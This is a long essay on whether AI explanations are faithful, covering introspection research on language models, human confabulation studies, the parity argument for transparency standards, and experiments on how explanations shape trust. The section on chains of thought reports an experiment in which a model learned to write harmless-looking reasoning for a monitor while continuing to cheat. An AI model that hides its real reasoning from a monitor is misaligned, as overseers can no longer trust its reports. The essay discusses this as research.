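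The explanation of 36 + 59 was wrong partly because the model described a method from its training data instead of the one it had used. To explain its method more accurately, a model would need some access to its own internal activity. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models lack this access. They say a model produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without information about how it produced the answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, which makes it hard to separate one from the other.

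That argument does not rest on an experiment, and its conclusion may be too strong. A model's internal activity can influence what it writes about itself if training has made the connection useful. Lindsey and colleagues found a limited case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays, it declined to answer. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when someone asks the model a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression occurred for the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model answered. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model named a sport for him too.

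So when this model says it doesn't know someone, the statement depends on an internal signal of whether it does. This signal is usually accurate, but not always. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Its familiarity features were weakly active, which suggests that the model recognised his name and answered as if it also knew his work.

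In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that accompanies a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In these cases, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The results depended on the strength of the added pattern and where in the network Lindsey added it.

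Another 2025 experiment found no such access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. If a model had access to its own state, its replies should predict its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they did not.

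The two results are compatible, because noticing an artificially strengthened pattern is a different task from reporting ordinary probabilities. Neither ability would be enough for a model to explain how it did a sum. To do that, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to report that it had estimated the total, worked out the last digit separately and combined the two. Researchers could test for this by changing the features for the estimate and checking whether the model's description of its method also changed.

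## Whether people's own imperfect explanations excuse those of machines

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. A defender of the parity argument can reply that people also misdescribe how they reach decisions, and that we trust them anyway. Psychologists have been testing the first claim since at least 1931.

### How well people explain their own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in 1977. In one of their own experiments, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked about it.

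Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third said the hint had helped. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had not, so even the correct reports from other people may have been guesses.

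Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common-sense theories of why anyone would act that way. In a related study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked participants to read a job applicant's file and rate her on several traits. They varied the facts in the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. For most traits, participants' claims about which facts had swayed them were closer to the guesses of people who had not read the file than to the facts' real effects.

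The most striking case comes from studies of split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow. The case shows that someone can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause or noticing the gap. It can't show how often people with intact brains do so, because the surgery had cut off the information he needed to explain his choice.

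Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested 120 people who had not had such surgery. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported later. Most explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected photograph showed, such as earrings. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

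Independent raters had judged the two women in each pair equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, so participants may have had only weak preferences to remember. But the effect also occurs with options that are easy to tell apart. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

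### Evidence that people know more than this

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that many such experiments underestimate what people know, because they ask about the wrong thing or ask too late. For example, people tend to look along a row of stockings from left to right. Some may keep the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before, and if all the pairs are identical, this rule leads them to the last one. Position then matters only because it sets the order in which they look. A shopper using this rule would be right to deny choosing by position, but wrong to say that the chosen pair had a better knit.

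Some of the influences that people failed to report may not have existed. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson cite, people with insomnia took a dummy pill that researchers said would make them alert. They reported falling asleep 28% faster, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. Almost all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them, and they didn't recognise the researchers' theory when they heard it. But Kellogg and Baron found the opposite effect in 1975. If the pill didn't help the participants sleep, they were right not to report that it had.

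In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson that several of the studies had used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the job applicant study and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

Adam Morris and colleagues recently tested people on choices between options with several listed features. They used each person's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person, then compared the estimates with the person's own description. The descriptions were largely accurate. People could not easily have produced them from a common-sense theory of how people choose, because different people gave the features different weights. However, the task made accurate descriptions easier, because participants could see every feature that mattered and made many similar choices, unlike the shoppers with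 the stockings.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that people report their thoughts well when they think aloud during a task, and less well when someone later asks them why they acted as they did.

So the first premise of the parity argument is true only in a modest form, which is that people sometimes invent reasons and cannot tell that they have. The experiments do not show how often this happens in ordinary life, because most of them relied on a hidden influence or a trick, much as the hint experiments on language models do.

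### An illusion of understanding other people

People also overestimate how well they understand the decisions of others. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked about 1,200 people online to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood a decision process. Some rated their understanding of an expert's process, and others that of an algorithm doing the same job. Half of the participants first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

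| Who makes the decision | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist diagnosing a disease from scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

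Participants felt that they understood the experts much better than the algorithms, but most of this difference disappeared when they had to explain what the experts did. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this false sense of understanding partly to projection, in which people assume that a judge decides as they would. In another experiment, participants rated how well they understood how they themselves would assess a defendant. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for a judge, but only at 0.48 with those for an algorithm. When participants first listed ways in which they differed from a radiologist, their overconfidence about the radiologist fell from 1.06 points to 0.36.

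The ratings measure people's sense of understanding rather than their actual understanding. Even so, the results support the suspicion that some of our comfort with human decision-makers is unjustified. That could be a reason to ask less of algorithms or, equally, to ask more of judges.

### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) give the best-known version of the parity argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They accept that transparency matters, but worry that regulators, because they overestimate how transparent people are, will demand more of it from machines than anyone could get from people.

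Their proposal relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without studying its code. People justify their actions to each other in such terms. A bank manager says that she refused a loan because she thought the applicant could not repay it, and nobody expects her to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of a machine's decisions should take the same form, which they consider preferable to describing its internal structure.

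In a later paper, John Zerilli added the requirement that the reasons offered for a machine's decisions let people predict its outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human decision-makers' reasons let people predict theirs. This makes the argument much stronger, because an explanation that merely sounds good would fail. But Zerilli also wrote that there is no basis for thinking machines' "reasons" would be less faithful guides to behaviour than people's are. That claim needs evidence, because it is about how well machines would meet the requirement.

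Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, but she learns nothing about why she got that score. Cappelen and Dever point out that people explained and justified their actions long before anyone knew how brains compute, and conclude that explaining what a system does doesn't require knowing its internal structure. They are tempted to go further and call such knowledge irrelevant, in which case studying a network's internal structure would be the wrong way to explain its decisions.

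The first conclusion is sound, but the further step does not follow from it. People walked for thousands of years without knowing any anatomy, yet a doctor may need it to find out why someone limps. Cappelen and Dever also treat it as indisputable that people succeed in explaining their actions, but Nisbett and Wilson disputed exactly that. The two claims are compatible only if an explanation can succeed without identifying the real cause.

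An explanation can leave out the actual cause of a decision if its purpose is to justify the decision. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever give the example of a tax on sugary drinks. Reducing childhood obesity may be a good reason for the tax, even if legislators passed it because they owned shares in bottled-water companies. The obesity argument justifies the tax but doesn't explain why it exists. Lucie needs to know which kind of reason she is getting. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have not given her a way to get a justification from SmartCredit. Their theory is meant to explain how its output can mean that she is a high risk, which they consider a necessary first step.

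### Equal opacity and unequal danger

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Hill disputes only the second premise. Hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, and we have long experience with them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. We can tolerate not knowing how a judge's mind works because we know roughly what judges will and won't do. If a new kind of human evolved as fast as AI and might be indifferent to our welfare, Hill thinks we should not entrust decisions to them either, so the higher standard for AI is not prejudice against machines.

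Hill applies this to discrimination as well as to fears that AI could destroy humanity. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that bias is not unique to machines, and that compulsory software updates could correct it much as continuing education corrects professionals. Hill considers this a powerful reply to the worry that machines will copy human racism, but it does not address the worry that they will develop new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them.

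More testing can uncover some unfamiliar dangers without explanations, as a defender of parity could answer, but testers have to think of the cases to test. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Few driving examiners would think to check for that. A faithful explanation of how the software recognised traffic lights might have suggested the test, whereas "it slowed down because it saw an orange light" would have sounded sensible and hidden the mistake.

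Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard in some situations. They suspect that whenever a technical detail makes a machine malfunction, people need an explanation of its design. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. "The software believed the plane was about to stall" is a fair explanation from the intentional stance, but an engineer could not tell from it what to repair.

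One could reply that this is a single standard for people and machines, under which reasons are enough while a system works properly and a malfunction calls for an account of the mechanism. When a surgeon's hand starts to shake, for example, we stop asking about her reasons and send her to a neurologist. But this reply concedes most of what Günther and Kasirzadeh want. With a neural network, it may also be unclear whether a surprising answer is a malfunction until someone has examined the mechanism.

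### Reasons as commitments

Uwe Peters questions whether human explanations are as poor as the parity argument implies. He points out that Zerilli and colleagues move from the claim that people are often wrong about their motives to the much stronger claim that human decisions are no more open to inspection than machine decisions. He also argues that when people give reasons, they both describe themselves and commit to acting on those reasons in future, and that others criticise them if they don't.

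Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, although the real cause was something else. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start to give experience the weight she claimed for it. Her explanation, though false when she gave it, would then be a better guide to her later decisions.

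Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants chose between the same faces again, those who had been tricked tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally chosen. In a study of political attitudes, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave participants false feedback about their own answers. Many accepted it, and the change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

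By contrast, a separate explanation program such as LIME has no effect on the network it explains. If the program wrongly attributes a network's predictions of reoffending to age when the network uses ethnicity, the network will keep using ethnicity and the explanation will remain false.

This difference is real but limited. A commitment affects only future decisions, so it doesn't help the applicant whom the recruiter has already rejected for a reason other than the one given. It can also turn an invented reason into a lasting habit, which makes the recruiter more predictable but not necessarily fairer. The contrast is also weaker for language models than for the systems Peters discusses, because a language model's explanation stays in its input during a conversation and can influence its later answers. That influence normally ends with the conversation, though, and the model has no colleagues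 who will later expect it to act consistently with its explanation.

### Institutions that check decisions

Jocelyn Maclure objects that the parity argument compares a single brain with a single network, although people rarely make important decisions alone. A judge works within a system of hearings, written rulings and appeals, which make up for some of what she cannot see in her own mind. Maclure argues that anyone whose rights or welfare depend on a decision is owed reasons the public can examine, and that organisations which automate such decisions should have a legal duty to provide them.

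Michael Da Silva replies that institutions can check AI systems too. Before a hospital uses a medical tool, the tool may have to pass clinical trials, an ethics board's review and a cost-benefit assessment, and get a regulator's approval. Doctors who use it must then follow professional guidelines. These steps can give the public good reasons for using the tool even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. Doctors have long prescribed lithium and acetaminophen (paracetamol) without knowing exactly how they work.

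Da Silva imagines a tool that has outperformed the average doctor for years on diverse groups of patients. A SHAP analysis then gives an odd account of which inputs mattered. He would investigate further but keep the tool in use. This seems right for the lower-risk tools he mainly defends, since the odd result might come from a fault in the explanation rather than in the tool.

Maclure and Da Silva disagree less than they seem to. Maclure accepts that social and institutional measures can sometimes solve the problem better than interpretable algorithms can, and Da Silva's reply shows that a hospital may be justified in using an opaque tool. But while a regulator's approval is a reason to trust the tool in general, it doesn't explain why the tool classified a particular patient's scan as malignant. If the tool also displays an explanation, the trials that established the tool's accuracy have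 not shown that the explanation is true.

### Three reasons to ask more of machines

Barez and colleagues address the parity argument in their paper on chains of thought. They accept that their standard is higher than the one people usually meet and give three reasons for it.

One argument for requiring a chain of thought to be faithful is that in critical fields we can check what people say against other evidence, such as official documents, whereas researchers often use a chain of thought without any such check. This is true of current practice, but it supports checking the chain of thought at least as much as it supports requiring faithfulness. A hospital could compare a model's stated reasons with a patient's records, just as it would a doctor's.

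Another reason is that training can, even by accident, separate a language model's stated reasoning from the computation behind its answers, while people normally receive no comparable training. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning text that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while it continued to cheat. People also learn to hide their motives, but a developer can apply such rewards across a huge number of training examples, and every copy of the model then has the resulting habit.

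Their remaining reason is that we are not legally or morally free to inspect people's thoughts at will, but we are free to inspect a model's activity. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a similar point about privacy without developing it. This reason is the most persuasive of the three, because it explains why we accept so little from people. We can accept a colleague's account of her decision without thinking it good enough, because it is all we can decently get. With a model, we can ask for more without wronging anyone. How much more to ask for is a practical question, because such inspection is laborious.

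### Defences based on usefulness

Some defenders of post hoc explanations use parity as one of several arguments. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) applies it to the explanations medical experts give, and adds that human explanations can also be biased and inspire too much confidence.

Hatherley and colleagues, however, base most of their case on results. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency maps. In another, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Such studies support their case better than parity does because they measure the effects of explanations. But the results depend on the task, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations made teams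 of people and AI perform worse.

Hatherley and colleagues also point out a weakness of reasons that justify a decision but didn't cause it. A manager might reject a project because it would threaten his own role, but say that there is no money for it. Even if that is true, it is a bad guide to what he will do next, since he would still reject the project if the money arrived. Similarly, a doctor might be right to remove a mole because of its irregular border, even if the network flagged it because of a ruler in the photograph. The network may then flag a harmless mole that was also photographed with a ruler.

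*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a different argument about scientific research, where the aim is often to learn about nature rather than the network. Suppose an explanation method suggests that a network distinguishes two species of grebe by the edge of the black cap. An ornithologist can examine birds to check whether their caps differ. If they do, the explanation has led to a discovery, even if the network used something else. Oh accepts that these methods only approximate the network and requires researchers to state the limits of their explanations and test the resulting ideas. The evidence for a discovery then comes from the birds, so the argument would not apply to someone who has only the explanation.

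Other philosophers think that accuracy makes explanations unnecessary. Alex John London, for example, argues that demanding explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose less accurate systems. Buijsman answers that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide when to follow it. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, mostly because they stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system 85% accurate than with one 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

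Buijsman thinks current explanations usually fail to solve this problem, and recommends avoiding uses in which AI largely makes the decision and a person merely checks it. An opaque system could still support someone who can explain the final decision without referring to the system. This proposal makes people's self-knowledge important again. If a doctor sees a network's warning before examining a scan, she may explain her diagnosis entirely by what she saw in the scan and sincerely deny that the warning influenced her, just as Maier's participants denied the influence of the swinging cord. Recording her opinion before she sees the warning would show whether it changed her mind.

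### Meeting the lower standard

The objections do not refute all of the parity argument. Nobody can reasonably demand a complete account of every calculation in a network, and for many everyday decisions a rough explanation may be enough. But an explanation still has to meet that lower standard, and the experiments with stockings and faces, which tested people, can't show whether a particular explanation of SmartCredit's output is even roughly right.

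Suppose, using invented figures for Zerilli's own test, that loan officers' reasons let people correctly predict 70% of the officers' decisions on altered applications. Explanations of SmartCredit would then also need to reach 70%. They might reach 95% or only 50%, and the bank can't tell which from the figure for loan officers. It could find out by deleting the late payments from applications that SmartCredit supposedly rejected because of them, then running the system again. It should also check how well people predict the new decisions without an explanation. If SmartCredit still rejects 90% of the altered applications, someone who always guesses "rejected" will be right 90% of the time.

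A false explanation could pass such a test. In Peters's example, the explanation is that a network predicts reoffending from age, although it uses ethnicity. If the two are strongly correlated in the records, people who believe the explanation will predict most of the outputs correctly. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs for similar records. But the explanation would badly mislead a court that wanted to know whether the network discriminates, and the court could find out only if someone varied age and ethnicity separately.

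## What human-like explanations do to the people who rely on them

Suppose a probation officer reads that a network rated a man likely to reoffend because of his age, although it used his ethnicity. She would consider age herself, so the explanation seems sensible, and she assumes it describes what the network did. The explanation leaves out how his age led to a high rating, so she fills the gap with what she knows about young offenders. The network seems to reason as she does, so she checks its rating less carefully than she otherwise would.

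This story is itself only plausible. Experiments have tested some of its steps much better than others.

### Sensible reasons and empty ones

People judge a system partly by whether its reasons make sense to them. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested this with explanations of an image classifier's decisions. When the explanations made little sense to a person, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. Because these participants trusted the classifier too little, the experiment doesn't show that sensible explanations make people trust a system too much. But if a developer replaced a faithful explanation about ripples with an unfaithful one about a red eye, people might well think better of the same classifier.

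Nourani and colleagues varied the explanations but not their description of the system, so their result does not show whether people trust a classifier more when someone tells them that it "thinks" or "focuses on" something.

An explanation may persuade people even if it contains no real reason. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said she had to make copies, which doesn't explain why she should go first.

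Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". People gave similar trust ratings with placebos and real explanations, mostly higher than the ratings without explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four of the ten people with placebos chose it, as did four of the ten with real explanations and none of the ten without explanations.

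With groups this small, the difference could be chance. The placebo explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. That promise may have persuaded them, rather than the mere form of an explanation.

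### Taking a text for the model's own reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers chose problems that the participants could follow but probably not solve. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different type of text with the answers. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments shown to the last two groups after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

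| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Text rated helpful for seeing how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column is good evidence for the second step of the probation officer's story. Participants were most likely to find a text helpful for seeing how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer if a different model had written it afterwards. They gave the lowest rating to DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning text, which is not necessarily faithful either but was at least produced before the answer.

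Reading the model's own reasoning text may not help much, because people can misjudge which parts of it mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used reasoning texts that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning clearly changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty university graduates then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four marked sentences would change a given later sentence if removed.

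Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular answer was correct on only 40% of the questions. Participants with a scientific education did no better, nor did those who used AI often. Accuracy was 38% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, which is below chance, on texts by Qwen-3.

One example shows both the strength of the result and a weakness. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week and asks for the total distance. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first.

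But the problem itself also gave the length of a sprint, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model might have stated the length a sentence later. The test therefore measures only what makes a model write a particular sentence at a particular point, and readers want to know more than that. Levy and colleagues also did not test how well people do the same task with reasoning written by a person. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about concluding from such a text that one step led to another, because the model may have used the words differently.

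### Accepting wrong answers

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures only partly support this. Reasoning text raised the acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points and did not change the acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 judgements per group. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation at all. It is more worrying that people who saw the reasoning text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, much like the participants in HIVE who judged bird labels.

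Arguments can shift people's opinions even on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings from an earlier study without arguments.

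An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 points in one set of questions and 0.45 in the other, but the wrong answers still averaged about 2.8, below "plausible". Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. So people don't simply accept an answer because a fluent text supports it. The arguments also didn't claim to describe how any model had reached an answer, so the experiment measures persuasion without the added authority of an explanation.

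In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people make many decisions with such texts. They asked 320 people to predict whether students had passed a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o made a prediction for every case, and three quarters of the participants also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they were right.

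Explanations did not make people more accurate. People followed the model's predictions significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw predictions alone, but the most extreme style of explanation increased reliance only a little further. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance occurred when the model was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not improve even though the model was usually right.

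The same experiment gives little support to the last step of this account, that people check less. People who saw the most persuasive explanations took longer to decide, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. Response times varied a great deal, so some people may have been checking and others may have been confused.

Seeing a model's errors only partly protects people from trusting it too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, on scientific reasoning questions, feedback made people harder to persuade if an assistant had a bad record. But even after four errors in a row, the assistant persuaded them 61% of the time. Participants who recognised that it was unreliable were unsure whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

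### A trial with biased models

Most of these participants were not experts in the task, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then diagnosed six more with AI predictions, using an ordinary model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that the model had used.

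| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model made clinicians' diagnoses worse, and the heatmaps did not add to the harm. With that model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made no difference. The trial gives no evidence that explanations harm diagnoses, but it does give evidence against the hope that clinicians will catch a model's errors if they can review its reasoning. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, traces that hope to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

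These heatmaps also looked wrong, unlike the probation officer's explanation. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray and to ignore its predictions. Instead, the clinicians became less accurate, mainly because they diagnosed more conditions that patients did not have. If an obviously odd explanation does not make trained people cautious, a sensible-looking one is even less likely to do so.

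Perhaps the clinicians invented a medical reason for the highlighted area, as pathologists tend to do with such maps. They may also have ignored the heatmaps or not known how to read them. The accuracy figures are consistent with all of these explanations. The trial was an online survey with written cases, and its participants were younger than clinicians generally are, so doctors seeing real patients might be more careful.

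### Tasks in which explanations helped

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. Hatherley and colleagues cite the lung-lesion study by Senoner and colleagues, in which saliency maps made radiologists more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. They also cite Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance on AI. In some of those experiments, people had to find the exit of a maze. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

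In both tasks, people could check the explanation against what they saw. A radiologist can examine the highlighted spot for a lesion, and anyone can follow a highlighted path to see whether it runs into a wall. Such an explanation is useful even if it is unfaithful, because a path that leads to the exit is right however the network found it.

Being able to check an explanation does not always make people more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised their accuracy only to 88.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

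Other good results may depend on the choice of cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the AI's advice in that study was correct. Anything that made people follow the advice, even a placebo, would have improved their accuracy. Only a study that includes wrong advice can show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

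Asking people whether an explanation helped them cannot replace such a test. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had influenced them.

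Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a language model's explanations as arguments to weigh. For example, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The experiment with exam problems partly supports this, since people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But in the study by Palta and colleagues, arguments on both sides also lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points, so reading more critically may also make people less confident.

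Herrewijnen and colleagues add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems too strong when the explanation cites evidence that a doctor can check against the patient's records. But it is right for anyone who needs to know what the system did, such as an engineer looking for a fault or a person who wants to challenge a decision.

### Explanations owed to the person affected

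None of these experiments documents a system in everyday use whose plausible explanation hid the real basis of a decision. To establish such a case, someone would need the explanation people received and an independent test of what the system computed. People who receive a sensible explanation have little reason to ask for that test, so a lack of documented cases would be weak evidence that such cases are rare.

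People subject to automated decisions are also in a worse position than the radiologists, who can compare the explanation with the X-ray. Someone who is refused credit has no similar evidence to check and cannot run the system again, so the law matters more to them than the design of the display.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Chung and colleagues describe how scholars disagreed about whether this meant a right to an explanation of the particular decision or only a right to learn how the system works in general.

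A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled (C-203/22) that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

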